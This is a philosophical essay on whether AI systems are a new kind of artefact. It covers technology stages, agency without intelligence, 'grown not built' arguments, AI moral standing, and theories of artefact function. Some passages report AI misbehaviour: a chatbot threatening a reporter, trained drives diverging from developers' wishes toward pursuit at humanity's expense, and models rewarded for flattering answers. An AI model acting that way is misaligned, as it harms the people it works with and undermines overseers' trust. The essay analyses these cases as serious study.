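|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extends a limb | Hammer, stick, dentist's probe |
| 2 | Redirects or multiplies the user's own force | Lever, pulley, gears |
| 3 | Draws on its own source of power | Steam engine, crane, traditional car |
| 4 | Controls itself by rules that people wrote | Industrial robot, expert system |
| 5 | Follows patterns that a large neural network has learned | Large language model |
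| 6 | Has conscious experience (hypothetical) | None so far |

In the first three stages, a person directs every movement. An experienced crane operator focuses on the load and thinks about the control levers as little as a walker thinks about her thigh muscles. A stage-four industrial robot works alone, but someone planned each of its movements, so an engineer can trace a wrong movement back to the instruction that caused it.

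Vacura puts older, rule-based AI in the fourth stage, along with the industrial robot. He therefore places the break within AI, between hand-written rules and neural networks, which are models with very large numbers of weights connecting simple units. He thinks that calling both "AI" has hidden how large the shift between them was.

On Vacura's account, fifth-stage systems are partly autonomous, and nobody can fully predict or explain what they do. He distinguishes several kinds of opacity. The systems have trillions of connections, too many for anyone to check. Nobody can fully reconstruct why a particular input led to a particular output. The system also works by an internal logic acquired in training, so it does not simply pass on its user's intentions as a cane does. People trust a crane because its movements are predictable and an engineer can find the causes of its faults, but they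 have only probabilities on which to base their trust in a neural network.

Vacura compares these systems to dogs, an example he borrows from the philosopher John Sullins. People breed and train dogs for their own ends, and a guide dog is in that sense a tool, but no amount of training makes a dog completely predictable. He thinks that neural networks resemble dogs much more than they resemble industrial robots, except that dogs are conscious. The comparison weakens his claim that the fifth stage is new, because people have lived with trained, partly autonomous and occasionally surprising helpers for thousands of years. If the stage is new, it would have to be because people built these helpers.

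Vacura calls the fifth stage a "qualitatively new form of technology", but it may differ from the earlier stages only in degree. He describes the stages as ideal types and expects some technologies to fall between them. Adler's test for a difference in kind is whether intermediates are possible, and here they clearly are. The estate agent's model of flat prices has a single weight and is as easy to read as a hand-written rule. More weights can be added one at a time, for the age of the building, the distance to the station and so on. The agent could still follow the model with ten weights but not with ten thousand, and no particular weight makes the difference.

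Vacura himself attributes the opacity largely to the number of connections. That puts transparent and opaque models on one scale, with at most a threshold between them. The difference is then superficial in Adler's terms, like that between ice and water, though it may still matter a great deal to a patient or loan applicant who wants to know the reason for a decision.

Some of the earlier transitions in the table look sharper. A steam engine has its own power source, unlike a pulley, and an industrial robot has a control system, unlike a traditional crane. A defender of AI could accept the whole typology and reply that new kinds of technology have appeared several times before, and that people learned to live with steam. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that AI systems differ from earlier technologies only in degree, and so needs another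 way to show that the dangers are of the usual kind.

Vacura also concedes that a neural network can work as the blind man's stick does, when it anticipates what its user is trying to do and corrects the user's movements to match. A driver whose car keeps her in lane, for example, may notice only the road. Containing a neural network is therefore not enough to determine an artefact's stage, which depends partly on how people use it, just as a rod becomes a lever when someone prises up a stone with it.

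### Machines in roles that people had

Johnson and Verdicchio drew attention to the people around AI to show that the machine is less of an independent actor than it seems. Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, also treats AI systems as sociotechnical systems, but concludes that they contain something new. An ordinary sociotechnical system, such as a railway, has three building blocks: technologies, human agents, and the institutional rules that govern how people treat one another and the technology. On an account van de Poel first gave in 2020, an AI system also contains artificial agents, which carry out tasks and play roles that otherwise belong to people, and technical norms, which govern artificial agents in the way that institutional rules govern people.

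A stock exchange might limit how much any one broker may trade in a day. A broker understands the limit and can break it, but may then have to pay a fine. If trading programs replace some of the brokers, a fine won't deter the programs, so somebody has to write the limit into their code, where it works as a cause rather than a threat. The exchange now has one set of rules for people and another for programs, and someone has to make sure that the two are compatible.

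Van de Poel sees AI programs as more than just another technology because they have three properties that only the human agents in a system used to have. They are interactive, meaning that they act on their surroundings and pick up signals from them. They are autonomous, meaning that they can change how they operate without a person stepping in. Together, these two properties make them adaptive, so they can adjust to the signals they pick up. He does not think that they have human intentions or moral responsibility.

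AI systems differ from other artefacts in how they go wrong. Van de Poel traces unintended consequences to three causes: designers' carelessness, a lack of knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, and indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on events that have not yet happened. More care helps only with the first. If a program keeps adapting, its behaviour in two years depends partly on the inputs it receives in the meantime, so even a very careful designer cannot settle that behaviour in advance. A system can even adapt until it no longer serves the value it was designed for, such as safety or fairness.

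On Jayanti's account, an AI system's function can differ from the intentions behind it. Van de Poel's account adds that the two may match perfectly at release and diverge later. He suggests that an AI system should store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one if the system develops badly, much as they sometimes undo a software update.

Van de Poel says that traditional systems also evolve in ways nobody foresaw, and that AI systems are only more likely to. On his account, then, a new kind of component makes a familiar problem more common. This is consistent, but it lets a defender of AI accept that the components are new and still say that the problem is not.

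It is also doubtful that the two building blocks distinguish AI from other technologies. Van de Poel defines AI broadly, as systems that carry out tasks for which a person would need intelligence, and he includes programs with hand-written rules. For that reason he does not treat opacity as a mark of AI, although Vacura makes it central. But the same reasoning counts against adaptivity. A chess program with hand-written rules may keep playing the same losing line. Many chatbots run on weights that stay fixed between updates, so they adapt within a conversation but learn nothing lasting from it. On the other hand, a heating system that learns when a family gets up is interactive, autonomous and adaptive to some extent, but few people would call it an agent.

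The account is more convincing as a description of roles. Kudina and van de Poel (2024) argue that people who study or design AI should ask how it will function in the wider system, as well as how effectively it achieves the goals set for it. If a machine takes over a broker's role, the exchange needs new rules, whether or not the machine differs in nature from a complex heating system.

### Agency without intelligence

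Van de Poel takes his three properties from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who makes the boldest claim of novelty. Floridi argues that AI solves problems and changes things in the world without understanding anything, whereas people had always assumed that whatever acts intelligently must be intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as a "radically new kind of agency" and not a new form of intelligence. Montanucci (2026), in *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of his book on the subject, reports that Floridi counts AI systems as agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but holds that they have no intentions, no consciousness and no ability to determine their own purposes.

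Floridi's evidence has changed over time. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, a 2023 editorial, he cited ChatGPT's blunders, such as its silly answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He thought language models do more than parrot their training texts, because they restructure what they have learned and produce new combinations. But an argument from blunders weakens as models improve, and later models seldom get riddles like this one wrong.

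In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi compared text to clean dishes. A visitor who finds clean dishes in Floridi's kitchen can't tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them, because the result is the same, and certainly can't infer that he and the dishwasher are the same kind of thing. Floridi thinks this now applies to text, since two quite different processes can produce it. His argument does not depend on AI systems making mistakes.

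He also imagines a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, where the system is assembling a million-piece jigsaw. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens* taking shape and concludes that whoever is assembling it must know what the picture shows. But on the system's side, all the pieces are white. The system has been matching shapes through an enormous number of computations, without knowing that there is a picture.

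The jigsaw shows that a system could produce a meaningful result without understanding it, but not that language models work this way, because Floridi stipulates that the pieces are white. Someone would have to examine a trained model to find out what it has learned about its subject.

Dishwashers are a problem for the claim that AI systems are a new kind of artefact. They have cleaned plates without understanding for decades, and pocket calculators have done sums the same way. If machines could already act successfully without intelligence, AI has only extended this ability to more tasks. Floridi almost says this when he predicts that people will remember our age for discovering "how much one can do by syntax", meaning by rearranging symbols without grasping what they mean. "How much" describes a difference in degree. He could reply that a dishwasher does one thing and does not adapt, whereas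 a language model can respond to almost any request. That is a big difference, but Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of generality already accommodates it.

Agency without intelligence may already exist in nature. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* refers to the botanist Stefano Mancuso, who describes plants as problem-solvers. Whether that makes plants intelligent depends on whether intelligence requires understanding and thought as well as problem-solving. If it does, plants had Floridi's kind of agency long before people built anything, and AI would be new only in being an *artefact* that has it. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to support the view that AI is a new kind of artefact.

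Other critics question each half of Floridi's phrase. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including Floridi's editorial, assumes that artificial systems can act and never examines how this is possible. Farrell and colleagues agree with Floridi that large models lack understanding, but they conclude that the models are not agents at all, because they think an agent must be able to set itself new goals. Their disagreement with Floridi is therefore partly about what should count as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, treats agency as central to how intelligence develops in both natural and artificial systems. On that view, the separation Floridi describes may not last, since systems might have to become more intelligent to become better at acting.

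Floridi holds that AI is a new kind of agency, but that only some of its dangers are new. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he sorts the ethical problems of AI into those that AI makes worse, those that return in a new form, and those without precedent. Bias and threats to privacy are much older than AI. Someone could therefore accept his account of what AI is and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how to deal with much of the risk.

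### How AI comes to seem ordinary

People often stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, and all four versions of the case have to account for this. Route planners and chess programs were once AI research projects and are now phone features. Something similar may be happening to chatbots. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, observes that everyday conversation about the ethics and nature of AI has waned as AI has become mundane, and attributes this more to familiarity than to knowledge.

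Defenders of the ordinary-technology view take this history as evidence about the latest kind of AI. Each earlier kind seemed extraordinary and then turned out to be a useful program, so this one probably will too. The history also gives them a good reason to distrust the impression a new system makes in its first year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* suggests that some of that impression arises because AI gets "closer to our skin" than other technologies. AI aims to build machines with features central to how people see themselves, such as thinking and feeling. Part of the shock would then come from people's view of themselves, and it could wear off without any change in the machine.

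For the same reason, the fact that people get used to a machine is poor evidence about what kind of thing it is. People got used to electricity, but it was still a different technology from steam. Vacura could add that route planners and the older chess programs mostly follow rules that people wrote, so they belong to his fourth stage, and we can learn little about the fifth from their history.

But some neural networks have become ordinary as well. Banks have used them since the 1990s to read handwritten amounts on cheques. These networks learned from examples, and nobody could easily say what each weight does, yet people regard them as office equipment. Anyone who thinks today's AI is a new kind of artefact therefore needs to identify something that a chatbot or a trading agent has and a cheque reader lacks.

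## The case that some AI systems are more than artefacts

Some people think that describing chatbots and other recent AI systems as artefacts is either false or leaves out something important, though nobody objects to describing a cheque reader that way. They offer three arguments, and it is possible to accept any one while rejecting the other two. The best known starts by comparing how developers make AI systems to growing a plant. The second holds that people can have duties towards an artefact, so calling an AI system one settles less than it seems to. The third, from the philosopher David Gunkel, rejects the practice of sorting everything into persons and things.

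### Grown or built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has said that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares developers to a gardener who chooses the species, the watering and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant.

Amodei infers from this mainly that AI systems are opaque, which he thinks lies behind many of AI's other problems. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour if they can't see what would produce it. They can't tell whether a trick will get past a model's safeguards until somebody tries it. Banks can't use such models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Opacity also makes it harder to judge whether a system is sentient, meaning able to feel anything. Amodei proposes research that would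 let people inspect a model roughly as a doctor inspects a brain with a scanner, and he says openly that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much darker conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 2*, the web page accompanying the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", rejects the idea that AI is "just another tool". In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Soares uses the Year 2000 bug to contrast AI with traditional software. By storing years as two digits, programmers had in effect told computers to treat 2000 as 1900, and they could find and change those instructions. But when a chatbot threatened a reporter, its makers could find no faulty line of code to correct. Soares suggests thinking of AI systems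 as more like "a strange alien organism" than a traditional program.

Growing something doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe, since farmers do it every year. AI Frontiers, in its *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), gives the missing steps. Evolution favoured people who enjoyed sweet food because such food contained energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains none. Training also rewards outward behaviour, so it may produce inner drives that match the makers' wishes only under the conditions of training. A sufficiently powerful system would then follow those drives at humanity's expense. (Whether they would be the system's own goals is a further matter.)

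Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, used stronger words in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he published on 13 October 2025. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He too described it as "more akin to something grown than something made". He concludes that some fear is appropriate, and that the public should make AI companies publish what they know about the risks. He adds that his view does not depend on whether the systems are really self-aware.

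Clark asks his audience to imagine a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says that it is a hammer. That would be astonishing because nobody taught the hammer to talk. But a chatbot has learned from text that contains a great deal about chatbots, and its developers usually train it to say that it is one. Clark is also thinking of other evidence, especially signs that a model can tell what situation it is in, but he allows that this might be play-acting. If that is possible, the word "creature" is better as advice about how carefully to treat the systems than as a description of what they are.

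Amodei and Yudkowsky agree that developers grow AI systems, but they disagree about what tends to result. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again compared training to growing, this time in reply to people who argue that an AI system, like a Roomba, has nowhere to get a murderous impulse from. Yet he also rejected the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power, which he thinks mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof.

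Mind Matters (2025) questions the premise that developers grow AI systems. It summarises the book's argument as moving from growing these systems, to losing control of them, to alien minds with goals. It also maintains that text generators cannot think. If true, this would count against the claim about alien minds, but grass grows without thinking, so the claim that AI systems are grown needs a different test.

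In one sense, growing something means setting up the right conditions and letting the details form without specifying them. Manufacturers grow the silicon for computer chips this way, by dipping a seed crystal into molten silicon and drawing it slowly upwards while the atoms settle into place. Nobody positions the atoms, but a chip is still an artefact. A product can be an artefact even if its makers don't understand how it forms. Brewers chose their grain and temperatures for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and beer was an artefact all that time.

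Aristotle's acorn grows in a stronger sense, because the source of the change is inside it. A model's weights change only while a separate program adjusts them. Soares similarly tells Mounk that people instruct the program that tunes the numbers, and that the AI is the tuned numbers. A system that ran its own further training would be closer to the acorn. Most of today's models are grown in the sense that silicon crystals are, but they lack the internal source of change that distinguishes oaks from beds.

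The point about control still holds, because the makers did not specify the system's details, and those details matter. This raises the question of whether makers who train a system still count as its designers, but it does not show that the system is something other than an artefact.

### Living artefacts

Even if AI systems did grow as oaks do, they might still be artefacts. Sperber (2007) argues in *Seedless Grapes* that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions all at once. The biological function of a wild grape's fruit is to attract animals, which eat it and scatter the seeds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, seedless grapes still have this kind of function, even though they seem to be purely a human product. They attract humans, who spread the vine by taking cuttings because they like to eat the fruit. The grape's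 biological and cultural functions therefore depend on each other.

The German philosopher Nicole Karafyllis calls such things "biofacts". A biofact is a living being that people bring about deliberately but that exists by growing, such as a genetically modified crop or a cloned sheep. Karafyllis, who edited the 2003 book *Biofakte*, wanted to challenge the habit of counting every living thing as part of nature. She also doubts whether growth was ever a reliable way to tell nature from technology.

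Whether something can be both an artefact and a natural thing depends on the meaning of "natural". If a natural thing is one that nobody made, then by definition nothing can be both. If it is one that lives and grows, a seedless vine is both, because the standard definition of an artefact does not exclude living things.

Philosophers disagree about whether to keep a strict boundary between artefacts and natural things. *Natürliche Artefakte* ("Natural Artefacts") replaces it with a continuum, because artefacts, once they exist, can take part in natural processes such as reproduction and evolution. Houkes and Vermaas put the burden of proof on people who deny the distinction. They point to disputes over whether anyone may copyright a genetically modified organism, or whether a restored landscape deserves protection as nature, in which both sides assume that the distinction matters.

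Siipi (2003), in *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, distinguishes living artefacts from other living things by arguing that an artefact needs a close connection between someone's bringing it into existence and someone's intentionally modifying it. An apple tree that sprouted by itself does not become an artefact when a gardener prunes it, because it already existed. A new variety that a breeder creates is a much better candidate. A language model easily meets the condition, because before training there is only a file of more or less random numbers, and training brings the chatbot into being by modifying them.

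So the fact that AI is grown does not show that it isn't an artefact, and being an artefact does not rule out having something in common with organisms. But biofacts give limited support to the idea that an AI system might have a mind. Breeders produced the sheepdog from wolves, which could already see, fear and feel pain, whereas AI developers start from numbers. The sheepdog shows only that an artefact can be sentient if its makers start from something sentient.

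### Duties to an artefact

The second argument needs no comparison with plants. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza accept that an AI system is an artefact and ask why that should matter. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain it.
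2. Some possible AI systems would not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So some possible AI systems would deserve the same consideration as human beings.

Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral standing, meaning what a being can feel, think and want, and how it relates to others. Being made in a factory is not a property of either kind. It could matter indirectly if things made in factories were never able to feel, but then the property bearing directly on their moral standing would be their inability to feel.

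Schwitzgebel and Garza consider the objection that a manufactured being owes its existence to its maker and therefore has a weaker claim on him. They imagine a robot with a mind like a human's, whose owner decides to stop paying its running costs and buy a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he calls it ungrateful, since it would never have existed without him. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making such a robot would instead increase what its maker owes it, much as parents owe their children more than they owe strangers because they are responsible for the children's existence.

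Purpose is the more serious difficulty, because artefacts exist to serve a purpose and many would say that people do not. Yet parents have sometimes used embryo selection to have a child whose tissue could save a sick sibling. That child exists partly to serve a practical end, but has the same moral standing as any other child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that people whose parents had chosen their genes might not see themselves as shaping their own lives. He thought designing people would wrong them, which makes sense only if they have full moral standing.

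The weak point of the argument is its second premise. Someone who thinks that feeling requires a living body can accept everything Schwitzgebel and Garza say about relevance and still deny that any system running on chips would qualify. The conclusion also concerns only possible systems and is no reason to think that any existing chatbot is among them. On this argument, though, calling a system "only an artefact" is not enough to show that people cannot owe it anything, so anyone who denies it moral standing has to say what it lacks.

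The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replies that people are asking the wrong question, because makers can choose whether to build robots that are owed anything. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), whose title she later regretted, she argued that robots should be servants that people own, and that makers have a duty not to build robots that people would have obligations to. Makers can, for example, keep a copy of everything a robot has learned, so that nobody would have a reason to rescue it from a burning house.

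A rule against building machines that can suffer is an answer about what to do, and it would be pointless if nobody could build one. If a careless company broke it, people could blame the company, but they would still have to decide how to treat the machine.

Bryson's later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), goes further. She argues that people make both AI systems and ethical systems, so societies decide, rather than discover, whether an AI system deserves moral consideration. She thinks they would do better to decide against it. This argument does bear on what exists, because if societies confer moral standing, no property of a machine could oblige them to confer it. But the same reasoning seems to apply to human beings. Most people believe that slaves had a claim to freedom before any law recognised it, and that the societies that denied this claim were mistaken.

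Bryson could answer that nobody designed human beings, whereas engineers can leave the capacity to suffer out of a robot. This is a good answer if engineers control which capacities their products have. But if training is like growing in that it can give a model abilities no one specified beforehand, "don't build it" may be hard to follow, because developers might not know what they had built.

Schwitzgebel and Garza agree with much of Bryson's practical advice, including that people should not create AI systems whose moral standing is unclear. They disagree with her about what would be true if everyone ignored this advice.

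### Persons and things

Both sides in that dispute assume that an AI system either has moral standing or is a mere thing. Gunkel challenges this assumption in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). He traces the division to Roman law, which sorted its subject matter into persons, things and actions, and argues that robots and AI systems fit neither of the first two categories.

Gunkel gives several reasons to doubt the division between persons and things. Treating AI systems as things conflicts with how people respond to machines that talk to them in their homes. Treating them as persons would normally require evidence of some qualifying property, such as consciousness, but philosophers cannot agree on the property or on how to detect it from outside. The law has also applied the division in questionable ways. Roman law treated slaves as property although they were plainly human beings, which is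 one reason Gunkel finds Bryson's model of the robot slave unhelpful. Modern law counts companies as persons although they have no feelings.

Gunkel proposes that when people encounter a robot, they should start by asking how they ought to respond to it, rather than first establishing what it is and then working out how to treat it. Moral standing would come from such relations. He takes this idea largely from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who applied it to other human beings. Gunkel does not conclude that robots are persons, and he doesn't want to add a third category for them.

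Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale oppose the whole discussion of robot rights in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, because they are part of how human beings live and act, and have no life of their own. They add that the closest legal precedent for robot rights is the rights of corporations, which have often strengthened companies against workers and consumers. A company whose product had rights might more easily avoid responsibility for what the product did.

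The legal warning is a strong reason to be careful about legislation, but it has no bearing on what AI systems are. The claim about the nature of machines is relevant to that question, but it has the same limit as Johnson and Verdicchio's similar argument. The mutual dependence of people and machines does not settle whether a machine could also have experiences.

Another objection is to Gunkel's central inference, that the categories fail because it is hard to tell which one a robot belongs to. Doctors sometimes can't tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, but nobody concludes that the distinction between conscious and unconscious patients has failed. Also, if relations confer moral standing, a much-loved toy would seem to have more of it than a hermit whom nobody visits. Gunkel can reply that he is concerned with how people *ought* to respond, whatever they feel. But then he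 needs a reason why they ought to respond to the hermit and not to the toy, and the obvious reason is that the hermit can suffer.

His case is stronger when he confines it to law. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person without deciding that the river had a mind. A legislature could likewise grant or refuse legal personhood to an AI system without settling what the system is.

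### How developers describe their own systems

AI companies disagree about whether AI systems are more than artefacts. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls Claude's constitution, on the character and values it wants Claude to have. The document presents Claude as a new type of entity, unlike either the robots of science fiction or a digital human. It compares itself to a trellis that supports a growing plant, an image Amodei had used for the conditions of training. It also describes Claude's moral standing as deeply uncertain. Anthropic had already acted on this uncertainty to a small extent in August 2025, when it gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had interests that such conversations could harm.

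In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, took the opposite position in an essay called *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*. He saw no evidence that any existing system was conscious. He worried about systems that merely seemed conscious, which he thought developers could soon build with existing techniques. He expected people to believe that such systems were conscious and campaign for their rights. He therefore urged companies to avoid designs that give that impression, and called research into the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous. Like Bryson, he is mostly giving advice about what to build. His advice even overlaps with Schwitzgebel and Garza's other recommendation to designers, that an AI system should provoke only the reactions its real moral standing deserves.

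Suleyman used less sober language in a 2024 TED talk, where he suggested thinking of AI as something like a new digital species. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since one can believe in a digital species that feels nothing, but they leave an audience with very different impressions.

Both companies sell AI systems, and either description can help them do it. Calling a product "a mysterious creature" makes it sound powerful and its maker thoughtful. Calling it "a tool for people" reassures business customers and spares the owner awkward questions about switching it off. Anthropic acknowledges in its document that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with less commercial pressure. But a claim can be true even if the company making it benefits from it, and some of what developers report goes against their interests. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Clark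 imagines Ford announcing that its cars may sometimes decide to run over crowds of people, and that this is a long-term research challenge. No car maker would want to publish this, but AI companies do publish similar warnings. These warnings are fair evidence that the companies' engineers cannot fully predict the systems, but much weaker evidence that the systems are creatures, because engineers have no special way to tell whether something is a creature.

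AI systems' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of what they are, because training can shape those descriptions. Anthropic uses the constitution in training Claude, so when Claude describes itself as a new kind of entity whose moral standing is uncertain, it may only be repeating what Anthropic wrote. If Suleyman's company trained a model to describe itself as a tool, that description would be no better evidence.

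## What gives an AI system its function

Whether a video recommender that makes people angry is doing its job badly depends on what its job is. Similarly, saying that a chatbot has gone wrong when it cites a court decision that never happened assumes some idea of what it was supposed to do. Philosophers disagree about where such standards come from.

On intentionalist theories, an artefact's function depends on what its designers or users intend or believe. On etiological theories, it depends on the artefact's history, either the effect for which people selected or kept it or the earlier artefacts on which they modelled it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also mentions causal-role theories, on which a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system. For example, a spam filter's function is what it contributes to an email service.

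### Four demands on a theory of function

Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes (2003), in *Ascribing Functions to Technical Artefacts*, make four demands of any theory of artefact function. It must separate proper functions from accidental ones, because a screwdriver is for turning screws even though decorators open paint tins with it. It must allow for malfunction, so that a kettle with a burnt-out element is still supposed to boil water. It must tie function to physical structure, so that nobody can turn a brick into a radio just by wanting it to be one. And it must cover wholly new artefacts. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of Gideon Sundback, the inventor of the zip, whose first zip was already for joining two edges of cloth, although no zip had ever done so.

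The zip is a problem for etiological theories because, if an artefact's function comes from what its predecessors did, an artefact without predecessors has no function. Vermaas and Houkes concluded that only an intentionalist theory could meet all four demands. Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that intentionalist theories, including theirs, fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. A decorator who opens paint tins with a screwdriver, for example, does so on purpose, has good reason to expect it to work, and may well teach the trick to an apprentice. If that is enough to create a function, opening tins is as much a function of the screwdriver as turning screws.

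Preston suspects that the four demands are inconsistent. She would drop the one about new artefacts because she thinks this better accounts for the social side of function. She gives up less than it seems, since Artiga reports that she recognises causal-role functions as well as etiological ones. Sundback's first working zip had a causal-role function because of what it did for a garment. But a prototype that jammed would have had neither kind of function, which is a strange result.

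### Beliefs, plans and histories

Houkes and Vermaas call their own theory ICE, after its intentional, causal-role and evolutionary ingredients. It states when a person may justifiably ascribe a function to an object. Let *a* be the person, *x* the object, φ a capacity such as boiling water, *p* a use plan for *x*, and *A* the knowledge or evidence on which *a* relies. Then

*a* may ascribe φ to *x* as a function, relative to *p* and *A* ⇔ I ∧ C ∧ E

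where ⇔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for these conditions:

- I: *a* believes that *x* can φ, and that *p* achieves its goal partly because *x* can φ.
- C: *a* can justify both beliefs by appeal to *A*.
- E: *a* passed *p* on to other people and told them of these beliefs, or *a* received *p* along with word that its designer holds them.

Someone unpacking a new kettle meets all three conditions. She believes that it can boil water, and that filling it and switching it on will get her a cup of tea partly because it can. She has grounds for these beliefs because she has owned other kettles, and the plan came from the manufacturer.

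Malfunction needs a further explanation, because an owner who knows that the kettle's element has burnt out no longer believes that the kettle can boil water. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction through use plans. People use an artefact properly when they carry out a plan that society recognises, usually because recognised designers devised it. Roughly, an artefact malfunctions when someone uses it properly and the plan still doesn't work.

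On the etiological theory, which Ruth Millikan developed with living things chiefly in mind and Preston extended to artefacts, the beliefs drop out:

*x* has the function F ⇔ people or nature reproduced things of *x*'s type partly because earlier ones did F

In Artiga's example from biology, the function of certain clusters of cells in the pancreas is to produce particular hormones, because this explains why evolution selected them. His example of an artefact is the points that hunters fixed to their weapons. People kept copying points that killed animals, so killing animals was their function. A badly made point that bounced off a deer still inherited this function from its predecessors, but failed to perform it.

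Training differs from this kind of history because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among rival copies. But many etiological theorists accept that learning from feedback can also confer functions, because feedback preserves whatever works. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that an influential group of philosophers thinks training confers functions in this way, though the paper disagrees with them. If they are right, the etiological theory can explain the function of a new model more easily than that of a new kind of artefact such as Sundback's first zip, because the model has gone through a long series of adjustments before anyone uses it, whereas there were no earlier zips.

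### One model at four stages

A hypothetical company trains a model to predict the next word, trains it further on people's ratings so that it gives helpful answers, and sells it to the public for legal questions. One customer, Ines, starts chatting with it in the evenings because she is lonely. The two theories give different accounts of the model's function and malfunction at each stage.

| Stage | Function on ICE | Malfunction on ICE | Function on the etiological theory | Malfunction on the etiological theory |
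|---|---|---|---|---|
| After next-word training | Serve as a base for further training | The usual further training produces nothing usable | Predict the next word | Giving a low probability to the word that comes next |
| After training to be helpful | Give helpful answers | A sensible request gets a useless answer | Help people, or win raters' approval | Failing to help, or failing to win approval |
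| On sale for legal questions | Answer legal questions, if the company has grounds for its claims | A customer follows the instructions and gets a wrong answer | As before, until success with legal questions keeps the product going | As before, and later also wrong legal answers |
| Ines's evening chats | Nothing new while she keeps them to herself | Nothing new | Nothing new, until many such users keep the product going | Nothing new, and later failing to keep such users |

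After the first phase of training, the developers plan to train the model further, so on ICE its function is to be a good starting point for that training. On the etiological theory, its function is to predict the next word, because training kept the changes to the weights that improved its predictions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers a closely related idea, that a model's training history determines what counts as success for it. Many people believe and write that a spoken contract is not binding, although in many countries it generally is. On the etiological theory, a model that completes the sentence their way performs its function even though the sentence is false.

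Ratings make the etiological answer less clear. Raters mostly prefer helpful answers, but they may also like confident or flattering ones. Training on their ratings favours answers that win approval, which usually but not always help. If the model's function is to win approval, a flattering mistake is a success, but if its function is to help, the same mistake is a malfunction. Philosophers of biology have long discussed a similar problem about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark things that move. The frog's evolutionary history fits both the claim that part of its brain was selected for detecting flies and the claim that it was selected for detecting small dark moving things. ICE avoids the difficulty here, because the developers believe, and tell their customers, that the model gives helpful answers, and they don't tell anyone that it is for pleasing raters.

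On the ICE theory, the model gains a new function as soon as the company puts it on sale, provided that the company has grounds for its claims. If the model then invents a court decision, it malfunctions, because the customer asked a legal question in the recommended way and got a false answer. This can happen without any part of the model breaking, unlike when a kettle fails because its element has broken. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* makes the general point that an artefact can malfunction relative to an intention while still operating according to its actual structure. On the etiological theory, the sale alone does not give the model its legal function. The model acquires that function only when success with legal questions becomes part of the reason the company keeps running copies of it and building successors.

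Ines has a use plan, and her experience gives her grounds to think it works. But nobody gave her the plan and she has not passed it on, so condition E fails, and the model has a new use but no new function. If she explains on a forum how to get a good conversation out of it, she becomes a designer of sorts, and E holds. Even then, the company could reasonably deny that a cold reply is a malfunction, because the plan that society recognises is still to ask the model about the law. That could change. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) takes up the legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between an object's design function and its use function, and notes that the use function can eventually become the proper function.

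Suppose that thousands of people do what Ines does, and that their subscriptions keep the company in business while its advertisements still mention only the law. The designers' intentions alone would not reveal this function. Similarly, in Artiga's example, a totem pole reinforces a group's identity even if nobody in the tribe consciously intends it to. Sociologists call this a latent function, and etiological theories allow for it. But the account they give may be unwelcome, because the company's income depends on people coming back, and lonely people may come back to something that leaves them lonelier. In that case, on these theories, the model's function includes keeping them attached, and making them lonelier is not a malfunction. The gap that Jayanti describes between intention and function therefore arises easily on the etiological theory, whereas on ICE it usually turns out to be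 a malfunction.

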